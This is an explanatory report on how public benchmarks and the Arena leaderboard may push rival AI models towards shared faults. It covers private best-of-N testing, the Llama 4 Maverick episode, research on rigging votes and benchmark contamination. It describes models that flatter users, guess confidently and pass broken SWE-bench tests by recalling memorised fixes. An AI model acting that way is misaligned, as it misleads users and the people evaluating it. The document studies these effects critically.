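# How shared benchmarks and public leaderboards push AI models towards the same behaviour

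## How AI models are scored and how scores shape them

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their rivals sell access to such models and cite public scores to support claims that theirs are ahead. Some scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Others come from Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena converts the votes into scores and ranks the models by score on a public leaderboard.

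Critics often say that rival companies build the same faults into their models by chasing the same scores. They point to models tuned to the tests, answers that are too long and flatter the user, and confident guesses when the honest reply would be "I don't know".

Shared faults matter because buyers judge models by comparing them with each other. A hospital might try out three vendors' models for summarising patient notes. If one model invents a detail in 2% of its summaries and the other two do so in 0.2%, a large enough trial will show which one to avoid. If all three do it in 2%, the trial will show no difference between them, and the hospital may assume that this error rate is unavoidable. To recognise it as a fault, the hospital would need a standard other than the competing models, such as a doctor who checks the summaries against the notes. Competition won't remove the fault either,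 because no vendor loses a sale over it.

### Right answers and preferred answers

On most benchmarks, each question has a known answer and the score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, so 435 correct answers out of 500 is 87%. People have to write the answers in advance (or, for programming tasks, the tests that working code must pass), so accuracy covers only what they thought to ask and were able to mark. "I don't know" usually scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing doesn't lower a model's score.

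Arena scores AI models by people's votes and has no answer key. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues launched it in May 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, with "anonymous, randomized battles" between models (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023). It filled a gap left by multiple-choice tests, which no longer resembled the open-ended ways people were using chatbots. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues named human satisfaction as the ultimate metric in conference slides also titled *Chatbot Arena*. Satisfaction and truth often go together, but a voter who asks about a drug interaction may not know which of two answers is true, and their vote still counts.

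Turning votes into a ranking takes some statistics, since a model that has met only weak opponents will have a flattering win rate. Arena began with Elo, the chess system, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. In December 2023 the organisers, a group called LMSYS, moved to the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the votes at once. They reported in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the ratings became much more stable. The model ties the ratings of two competitors, R_A and R_B, to the chance that A wins:

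P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) uses code borrowed from Arena's own notebook, which contains the constants 10 and 400. If model A leads model B by 100 points, its expected share of the votes, leaving ties aside, is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. A computer finds the ratings by searching for the set that makes the votes people actually cast most probable.

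*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena, sets out the assumptions behind the method. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that also competes on Arena.) The battles must be a fair sample, and every model must be connected to every other through some chain of opponents. Results must also be transitive, because if A beats B and B beats C, the method predicts that A will beat C, even if those two never meet.

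The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. Arena scores would therefore stay the same if every company's model became more flattering overnight but each pair still split the votes as before. On an accuracy benchmark, by contrast, a weakness that all models share lowers all their scores, provided the benchmark tests for it.

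Small voter preferences can also change rankings near the top. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the company's open-source ranking code, includes a sample table of ten leading models from 2025, with scores from 1124 down to 1061. By the formula, the leader would beat the tenth model only 59% of the time. A habit that raises a model's share of the votes against an equally good model from 50% to 53% is worth 21 points, enough to move the tenth model past the fourth, which is 18 points ahead.

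Voters respond to things other than the answer. In May 2026, Arena reported two such effects in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, both in battles that interrupt an ordinary chat. People favoured the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had handled the earlier part of the chat had an advantage. Arena added a term to its equation to account for each bias. This kind of correction works for a bias that someone has noticed and can measure.

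### How a score gets into a model

Companies build a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge but no settled way of answering questions. Post-training then shapes how it answers. Engineers train it on examples of good replies and use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This second stage heavily influences how long the model's answers are, how warmly it treats the user and how readily it admits ignorance.

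A score changes a model most directly when it is used as a training signal. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's final answer with the key and return 1 or 0, which is how benchmark accuracy is scored. For open-ended questions, engineers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, on pairs of answers labelled with the one people preferred. The reward model learns to give each answer a number so that the gap between two numbers predicts the human choice, usually using the Bradley-Terry equation again. If people tend to prefer longer answers, for good reasons or bad, longer answers get higher numbers, and the model being trained learns to write them.

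None of this requires a public leaderboard. A company could hire its own raters, train a reward model on their choices and get the same lean towards length. This is a serious problem for the claim that shared public scores push models towards the same behaviour, since a fault found across models may come from a training method they share.

Scores also influence which training data developers choose. A team that sees a weak result in organic chemistry can collect more chemistry problems, which may teach the model chemistry or mostly teach it that benchmark's style of question. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, developers who test an unreleased model on the site also receive conversation data "to help them improve their models".

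Leaderboards can also affect which version of a model a company releases. A company usually finishes development with several variants that differ in their post-training but are about equally good overall. Arena lets developers test several variants before a release, and Singh and colleagues describe how a clear lead on an Arena-style leaderboard can decide which one is chosen. If the variant that praises the user a little more also scores a little higher, and the company releases it for that reason, the public gets a more flattering model even if no variant was trained on votes.

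The version of Meta's Llama 4 on the leaderboard in 2025 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement by the site's operators that Willison (2025) reproduced.

In all these cases, the critics fear the effect described by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A model's score depends partly on the quality people care about and partly on other things, such as formatting, familiarity with the test or luck. While nobody is trying to raise the score, a higher one is decent evidence of higher quality. Once people are trying, they'll take the easiest gains, and some of those will come from formatting and familiarity, so the score will rise by more than the quality does.

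When several companies are judged by the same score, the easiest ways to raise it are the same for all of them. This links Goodhart's law to shared faults, but the link is weaker than it may look. The law can't be used to predict how far a score will drift from quality, or whether companies will take the same shortcuts or take them equally far. Quality may well be rising the whole time. In its reply to the audit, Arena argued that helping providers identify their best models is "a good thing", which is true to the extent that the model voters prefer really is the best. Companies also weigh other evidence, and Singh and colleagues themselves describe the choice of a final model as a compromise across a broad range of evaluations, including the leaderboard.

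### How far companies share their targets

Launch announcements show the overlap in benchmarks. The 2025 announcements of OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all included results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A company can report a result on a test without having trained its model for it.

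Arena is a more complete example of a common target, because nearly every developer has models on it. In September 2026 alone, according to its changelog, Arena added new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek to its text leaderboard. The top places have changed quickly. Singh and colleagues describe a week in November 2024 when a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. Companies also advertise their rankings. In May 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as first across the leaderboard, according to ZDNet Korea's AI-assisted summary of a paper by the researcher Sam Hind.

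The site has become a business that sells to the companies it ranks. It began charging for evaluations in September 2025. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and changed its name from LMArena to Arena. LMArena (2026), in its press release on the funding, reported an annualised run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of over $30 million in December 2025. By June the run rate had reached $100 million. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, noted that this is not recurring revenue, because it depends on how much customers use the service. Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive and co-founder, reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*.

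According to LMArena's press release, its customers OpenAI, Google and xAI all use its evaluations to improve their models for "production use cases and user preferences". Angelopoulos told voters that they were "guiding AI towards your values". Arena and its critics therefore agree that votes steer models, but disagree about whether the direction is good. However, Arena sells evaluations, so it has an interest in their being influential, and neither statement shows how large the influence is.

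Arena now also scores models on measures other than votes. Since June 2026 it has ranked them on long practical tasks, using signals such as whether users download the resulting files or express disapproval. In October it added an index of failures that includes unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a job. Companies may eventually tune their models for these new shared targets too.

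### What it means for models to be alike

The claim that the models all have the same faults can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

AI models can be alike in having the same kind of fault. BullshitBench, a test that Arena described in March 2026, consists of questions built on nonsensical premises, to which the right response is to object. Across more than 80 models from all the major providers, the share of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. Even the best model failed to object clearly to some questions, but the scores varied so widely that a buyer would still learn a great deal from comparing the models.

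Two models can share a fault in the sense that they have it at the same rate. Suppose two companies' models each invent an answer to 10 questions in every 100. A hospital comparing the two vendors would find no difference in this respect. But the models may invent answers to different questions. If their errors are independent, both will invent an answer to the same question only about 1 time in 100, and a user who puts each question to both will usually see them disagree when one of them is making things up.

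Models can also behave alike by giving the same wrong answer to the same question. For example, two models asked when an obscure composer was born might both say 1871 when the correct year is 1874. A user who checks the first model's answer with the second then becomes more confident in the mistake.

This report uses "convergence" for growing likeness in any of these senses, and different senses suggest different causes. A scoring rule that rewards guessing could plausibly make every model guess, and strong pressure from the same rule might bring their guessing rates closer together. But the rule doesn't explain why two models would both guess 1871. That would require a common source for the guess, such as a web page with the wrong date that both companies used in training.

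## How companies can raise an Arena rank without a better model

Meta tested at least 27 unreleased model variants on Arena under anonymous labels in early 2025, before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found this in an audit of about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the auditors worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena and would gain from rules that held back its larger rivals. Arena disputes some of the audit's figures but confirms that it lets companies test unreleased models anonymously.

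### Testing many variants in private

A developer can add an unreleased model to Arena without revealing its name. Visitors vote on its answers as they would on any other model's. Once there are enough votes, Arena gives the score only to the developer, who can then release the model or drop it. Testing N variants this way and publishing only the highest scorer is called best-of-N selection. The public sees one score and doesn't learn how many other variants the developer tested.

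The auditors sampled battles on the site from January to March 2025 and tracked the anonymous models in them to find out who was doing this. Besides Meta's 27, they traced 10 to Google, and Amazon was another heavy user. They found only one from Reka, a small startup, and none from universities. Cohere had four, which the auditors had submitted for their own experiments. These counts cover the main leaderboard. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

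The auditors never saw the private scores, so they couldn't check whether Meta published its highest-scoring variant or how far that variant led the others. They suspect that the practice is older than their sample, because Google took first place twice in November 2024, a week apart, and a week is too short to build a new model. This is a reasonable argument that Google was testing several variants at once, but it doesn't show how many points, if any, Google gained by doing so.

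### How much the best of several scores overstates a model

An Arena score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so two identical models will usually get slightly different scores. Anyone who picks the highest of several scores will tend to pick a lucky one. Suppose N variants have the same expected score, and call their measured scores s_1 to s_N. Then for any single variant k,

E[max(s_1, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

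as long as there are at least two variants and their scores vary at all. A score that a developer has picked for being the highest breaks the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of a fair sample.

The gain depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 variants will score about 15 points above the average variant, and the best of 27 only about 20 points above it.

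Ten points is a realistic amount of random variation in an Arena score. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points from chance alone. Arena can report on an unreleased model after as few as 1,000 votes, when the standard error is about 11 points. After 3,000 votes, it is about 6.

The table gives the expected lead of the best-scoring variant over the average one, in points, for three amounts of scatter.

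| Variants tested | Standard deviation of 5 | Standard deviation of 10 | Standard deviation of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 | 42 |
| 20 | 9 | 19 | 50 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 | 54 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 | 61 |

Much of the dispute between the auditors and Arena is about how much testing many variants raises the best score. The auditors simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and reported that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 27. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the gain at about 100 points from only 10 variants. The two figures can't both describe one simulation, since testing more variants should raise the best score. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier draft. In its reply to the audit, Arena disputed a claim of "100+ points" and objected that the original plot came from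 bell curves whose width the auditors had chosen arbitrarily.

Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, slightly less than voting luck alone would produce by the rough formula above. So Arena seems to have assumed that the variants were equally good and counted only the luck.

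Real variants also differ in how much voters like them, and this part of the gain doesn't shrink as more votes come in. Suppose the variants' true appeal has a standard deviation of 6 points and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 8. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 points, and the best of 27 leads the average by about 20. On average, 36% of that lead (6² out of 10²), or about 7 points, is real, and the other 13 are luck. Once the model has ten times as many votes as it had in testing, the 13 points from luck shrink to about 1, but the 7 real points remain.

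The 7 points matter more than the 13 in whether shared scores make rival models alike, because luck could favour a terse variant at one company and a chatty one at another. But if Google, OpenAI and Meta each release whichever variant the same voters like best, all their models will lean towards those voters' tastes. A variant can win votes by writing longer answers or agreeing with the user, although Arena argued in its reply that any sizeable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements".

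### A live experiment with five-point problems

In March 2025, the auditors also tried private testing themselves, with two of Cohere's Aya-Vision models. First they submitted two identical copies of the smaller one, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other developers between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points.

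Arena replied that the ranges overlap and that the gap is ordinary statistical noise. It is right about the noise, because with ranges that wide, two identical models should land at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But the auditors' argument holds even if the gap is only noise. A developer that can submit the same model twice and publish the higher score gains those points without improving the model, at least until new votes arrive.

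They then submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists by Cohere's internal measures. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. The error ranges overlap slightly, since the lower score could be as high as 1077 and the higher as low as 1072. Luck alone would produce a 38-point gap about three times in a hundred, so the variants probably did differ in their appeal to voters, though the true difference may well be smaller than 38 points. One pair of models from one company is too little evidence to establish what a typical developer would gain.

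### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, one of the models in the family, which was enough for second place. The score belonged to Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta described in a note to its announcement as a version optimised for conversation. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

People who compared the two versions noticed that the experimental one wrote much longer, chattier answers with many emoji. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Arena's operators wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have been clearer about the customisation. They promised to tighten the policy and add the downloadable version to the leaderboard. Once added, it ranked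 around 32nd.

Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants, that this one happened to do well on Arena, and that developers could now customise the open version themselves. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

A fall of some 30 places is far too large to be explained by lucky votes. The two versions answered differently, and voters much preferred the chatty one. This is the clearest known case of a company shaping a model to please Arena's voters. It is less clear what the case shows about shared faults, because the people who downloaded Maverick didn't get the chatty version. The ranking misled them about the model they were getting, but a leaderboard changes how models behave in ordinary use only if companies release the versions that win.

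### Who gets the votes

Private testing also lets companies collect more data from Arena. When the auditors ran three variants instead of one, the share of users' prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A company that serves its own models to Arena sees every prompt those models receive. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers often have to request the data, and can get only 20% of the conversations involving their models.

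Arena also showed some models more often than others. Google's and OpenAI's most-shown models each appeared in 34% of battles on their busiest days, compared with 22% for xAI's, 18% for Meta's and 3.3% for Reka's. Singh and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Extra battles make a score more precise but don't raise it by themselves. They are mainly useful to a company as data, since training on Arena conversations can improve a model's results on similar questions.

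Models also disappeared from battles without notice. Arena had officially retired 47, but the auditors found 205 whose share of battles had fallen to almost zero. This can distort a ranking because, if the opponents that link two models are gone, the comparison between them rests on older votes, cast when users may have been asking different things.

### Arena's reply

Arena denied favouring big companies. It wrote that any provider may submit as many variants as it likes, as long as there is capacity, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more models. It also said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Arena's count includes image-reading models, which may explain why the auditors reported only four for Cohere.

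The auditors had also called private testing an unstated policy. Arena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. The older rules support both sides to some extent. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* said that providers could test unreleased models anonymously. But Arena also promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version didn't. A small developer reading the rules could have learned that private tests existed, but not that a rival might run 27 of them. In its published policy, LMSYS (2024) also promised that outsiders would be able to reproduce the evaluation, including how it selected models, but they can't do that for variants that a company tests and withdraws.

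Arena said that an early version of the audit had undercounted open models. The audit had put open-source models at 8.8% of the leaderboard, but it left out open-weight models such as Llama and Google's Gemma. Arena included these and put the share at 40.9%. It acknowledged that it shows the best models more often, and said this makes the site more pleasant to use. It also objected to the claim that Arena data can improve a model's performance by 112%, because the auditors had measured this on a separate, fixed test scored by an AI judge instead of human votes.

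These answers address the charge of favouritism better than the charge of selection. Equal access to private testing would be fairer to Cohere, but the published scores would still be the best of several tries, and more companies would use the same votes to choose their models.

### The rules since then

By September 2025, Arena had written most of its promises into its rules. Under its policy (LMArena, 2025), all providers may test multiple variants before release, and the score of a model tested this way stays preliminary until enough new votes have come in after release. In its reply, Arena had proposed this label only for companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel, and only until 2,000 new votes arrived. The rule it adopted covers every model that was tested anonymously, but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. Arena also began to keep a public list of retired models.

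According to its changelog, Arena also introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025. The scheme gives more weight to battles between models that appear less often, so that a heavily promoted model doesn't dominate the calculation. It also widens the error ranges and produces more ties in the rankings.

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Maverick problem. A company that wants a public score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. It must also promise publicly to make the model generally available within two weeks, and it must keep the model available for at least 30 days. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

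Arena's April 2026 policy also let a provider choose the system prompt for its public model, meaning the standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. A provider could have used those instructions to ask for a style that voters like. This option doesn't appear in the current rules, so Arena seems to have removed it later that year.

Best-of-N selection is still allowed. A provider may test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena shares the results with that provider alone. The provider can also withdraw a variant before its test ends; only tests of public models have to run to the end. The rules don't require a company to disclose how many variants it tried. The preliminary label warns readers that a new score may be partly luck, but they can't tell whether the company picked its model from 2 candidates or 40.

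### How few votes decide first place

Even without private testing, a few votes can decide a narrow lead on Arena. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined a public set of 57,477 Arena votes in which one preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first and an older preview ranked second. Deleting two votes reversed their order, and deleting three changed which models were in the top five.

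Testing every pair of deletions would have meant recalculating the ranking about 1.65 billion times. The researchers instead estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. The reversals they report are therefore certain, though the method can miss others.

Both decisive votes were upsets, in which the older preview lost to the models in 43rd and 45th place. Upsets have a large effect on Bradley-Terry scores because each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. If a model has a 90% chance of winning and wins, the pull is 0.1 upwards. If it loses, the pull is 0.9 downwards, so it takes nine expected wins to balance one loss. A vote from someone who misread the answers or clicked the wrong button can therefore affect the score more than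 several careful votes.

The ranking is this fragile partly because the top models are so close, and rankings other than Arena's can be fragile too. Huang and colleagues found that removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in an NBA ranking. MT-Bench, a smaller test with 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. It hardly matters to users which of two nearly identical versions of GPT-4 ranks first, but it matters more to a company that wants to announce that its model is number one.

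Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, worked with the same Arena votes. They could change the leader by deleting five votes or by switching three from one side to the other. A stricter test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by more than the error ranges of both, took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. Random changes barely moved the overall ranking, though they tried no more than 30. Ordinary noise is therefore unlikely to scramble the whole leaderboard, but someone who knows which votes matter could change the top of it by altering only a few.

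### Manipulating the votes

Researchers have tested several ways to raise an Arena rank without a better model. Their experiments show that the rankings are vulnerable, but none shows that a company has manipulated Arena. Vote-rigging would leave the model unchanged, so it could make a leaderboard wrong without making rival models more alike.

An attacker who wants to vote for a particular model first has to recognise its answers. According to the review of earlier work by Huang and colleagues, attackers can do this accurately, and a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million can significantly change the top of the ranking. A new model's score may depend on only a thousand or so votes, so the site's large total offers limited protection. If 100 of a model's 1,000 votes are rigged wins and it splits the other 900 evenly, its share rises from 50% to 55%, which adds about 35 points to its score.

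Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tried three kinds of manipulation on a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. In strategic voting, the attacker votes for the favoured model whenever it appears. When it doesn't, the attacker votes for the weaker of the two models shown, to lower the scores of the favoured model's rivals. With up to 10,000 added votes, about a tenth of the total, this method raised some models by as many as 15 places and put 15 different models into the top five. A slower method, which recalculated the scores before each vote, raised some models by 20 places. Gains of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes.

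Strategic nomination means adding extra models to the leaderboard. This can change the order of the existing ones because results don't fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. A model may do better against one opponent than its score predicts, and adding copies of that opponent multiplies the advantage. Ten copies typically raised the favoured model by one to seven places, but one model rose from 19th to 4th. Arena has some protection because it decides which models to list and accepts only publicly available ones.

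The third method is strategic prompting. The attacker asks questions only in areas where the favoured model is strong, such as a language that its rivals handle badly, and then votes honestly for the better answer. Combining the methods lifted some models by up to 45 places. Fleisig and colleagues point out that even an arena run impartially and in good faith would be exposed to these methods if it lets people choose their own prompts, cast votes freely or submit models.

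Arena has added filters that make such attacks harder. Since July 2025 it has limited how often the most repeated prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes, and has improved its detection of conversations in which users try to get a model to reveal its name. In September 2025 it began to discard votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. But Fleisig and colleagues could recognise open-weight models more than 80% of the time by calculating how probable an answer's wording was under each candidate model, which doesn't require asking the model anything suspicious. Honest votes on questions in a well-chosen language would be even harder to filter out, because they look just like the votes of people who speak it.

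## Training on data that resembles the test

A company can also raise a model's score by changing the model's training data. To get a better result on a benchmark of 500 school arithmetic problems, for example, it could train the model on those problems and their answers, or buy 50,000 others in the same style and train on those. It could also try to improve the model's reasoning with numbers more generally by training it on physics exercises and company accounts as well as school problems.

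Any of these can raise the score on the 500 problems, but their effects on new questions differ. A model that has only memorised the answers will do no better on a 501st problem by the same author. Practice on similar problems will help with the 501st, but perhaps not with the same calculation in a customer's long email. A model that reasons better should do better on both.

### Where practice becomes cheating

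Training on the test questions themselves is called contamination. It is the only one of these practices that is clearly cheating, at least when a company does it on purpose. People use a model's score on 500 problems to judge how it will handle other problems, and memorised answers don't show that. Contamination can also happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text and many benchmarks are on the web.

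Opinions differ on whether it is acceptable to train a model on questions similar to those in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, wrote that this kind of preparation "is not a malpractice". Developers are supposed to turn a next-word predictor into something that can answer questions, so it would be odd for them to ignore what the questions look like. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) is stricter and counts a model as contaminated if it has trained on the same kind of examples as the test. It was concerned with claims that a model can learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples, which mean little if the model already knew the task. A buyer who needs that exact task done may not care how the model learned it.

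Some researchers openly train towards benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of web documents by how close they are to benchmark examples. A classifier then learns to predict those scores and ranks billions of other documents for use in pretraining.

Developers who train on tasks similar to those in a test may still check that their training data doesn't include the test itself. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrases.

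Overlap between training data and a benchmark doesn't always inflate scores. *DataComp-LM* (2024) removed text that matched questions in two popular benchmarks from its training data and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's scores on those benchmarks didn't fall.

### What Arena data did to one model

Arena has no answer key to memorise, but training on its data can still help a model score well. To measure how much it helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, training each one further on about 166,000 examples. The copies differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

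They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena users had written. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers also ran the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, to see whether any gain carried over to other tasks.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
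|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If human voters had split the same way, the Bradley-Terry formula would put the whole gain at about 205 points, about 154 of them from the first 30%. MMLU accuracy fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were "highly specific" to Arena. The MMLU result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because MMLU mainly tests whether a model can pick the right option. A model that had learned to explain things more clearly to anyone would also improve on ArenaHard but not on MMLU. Open-ended questions from people who don't use Arena would be a better check.

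Arena objects that no humans voted in this test, which is a good reason to doubt the size of the gain. The auditors chose ArenaHard because its rankings of models have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test that ranks existing models correctly may still overrate a model trained on closely related prompts. A gain of 205 points would be more than three times the gap between first and tenth place in Arena's own sample table. The objection is less convincing as a reason to expect no gain. GPT-4o judged answers to Arena-style prompts to be much better after the training, and human voters would probably have noticed some of the difference.

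Arena's visitors also submit some prompts that are identical to earlier ones, not just similar. Of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. A company with December's data therefore had some of January's test questions in advance.

Arena's visitors also have narrow interests in some areas. A released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. Training on such data prepares a model for these visitors, who are disproportionately software developers.

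### OpenAI's audits of two programming tests

Memorisation is a greater danger for benchmarks whose answers are public. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and must write its own fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems to remove unfair ones, and it became a standard part of model launches.

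On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company had investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports both faulty tests, which lower scores, and contamination, which raises them.

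To look for faulty tests, engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, the hidden tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix failed if it gave the function another name. Other tests checked for extra features that weren't in the description. A model can fail such tests however well it programs and whatever data it trained on. If none of the 82 problems could be solved fairly, the highest score a model could honestly get on the whole benchmark would be about 84%.

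The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems that o3 struggled with. OpenAI didn't report how many of the other 362 have faulty tests, so the figure isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark.

To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had access to the official fixes and had 15 turns to draw out material each model had memorised. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem after being given a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and official fix from the problem's identification number alone.

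This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems or their solutions. OpenAI didn't publish how many problems were contaminated for each model, or an estimate of how many points each had gained. The three companies may not have trained on the benchmark deliberately, because many developers train on the open-source projects that the problems come from. The identification numbers contain the project's name and the number of the original code change, so even Gemini's recall could have come from the project's public record. Here, rival companies' models have the same flaw because they learned from the same code, whether or not any company was trying to raise its score.

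Contamination helps a model more when the tests are faulty. If a hidden test requires a particular name that a programmer couldn't fairly be expected to know, a model that has memorized the official fix can still pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called edit_only that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

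OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too, this time because of faulty tasks. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

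Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores, because an incomplete fix can pass when the tests check too little of the requested feature. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which means the best model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. The agents and researchers considered 200 tasks broken, leaving 531, so the model must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Lax tests may explain many of these passes. A model might also have guessed an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, as skilled programmers sometimes do.

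Outsiders can rarely check for contamination directly. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that no figures are public for most models on how much their training data overlaps with the tests, and that only the developers have the data. Everyone else must rely on indirect methods, such as testing what a model has memorised or giving it a new version of an old test.

### A fresh copy of an old test

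The best-known new version is GSM1k, modelled on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K. OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, so its problems had been online for years when *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k. People wrote the 1,205 new problems without any help from AI, and the researchers kept the problems private. If a model had memorised GSM8K, it should do worse on GSM1k.

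This comparison only works if the new problems are as easy as the old ones. To check, the researchers asked people to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a timed test, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

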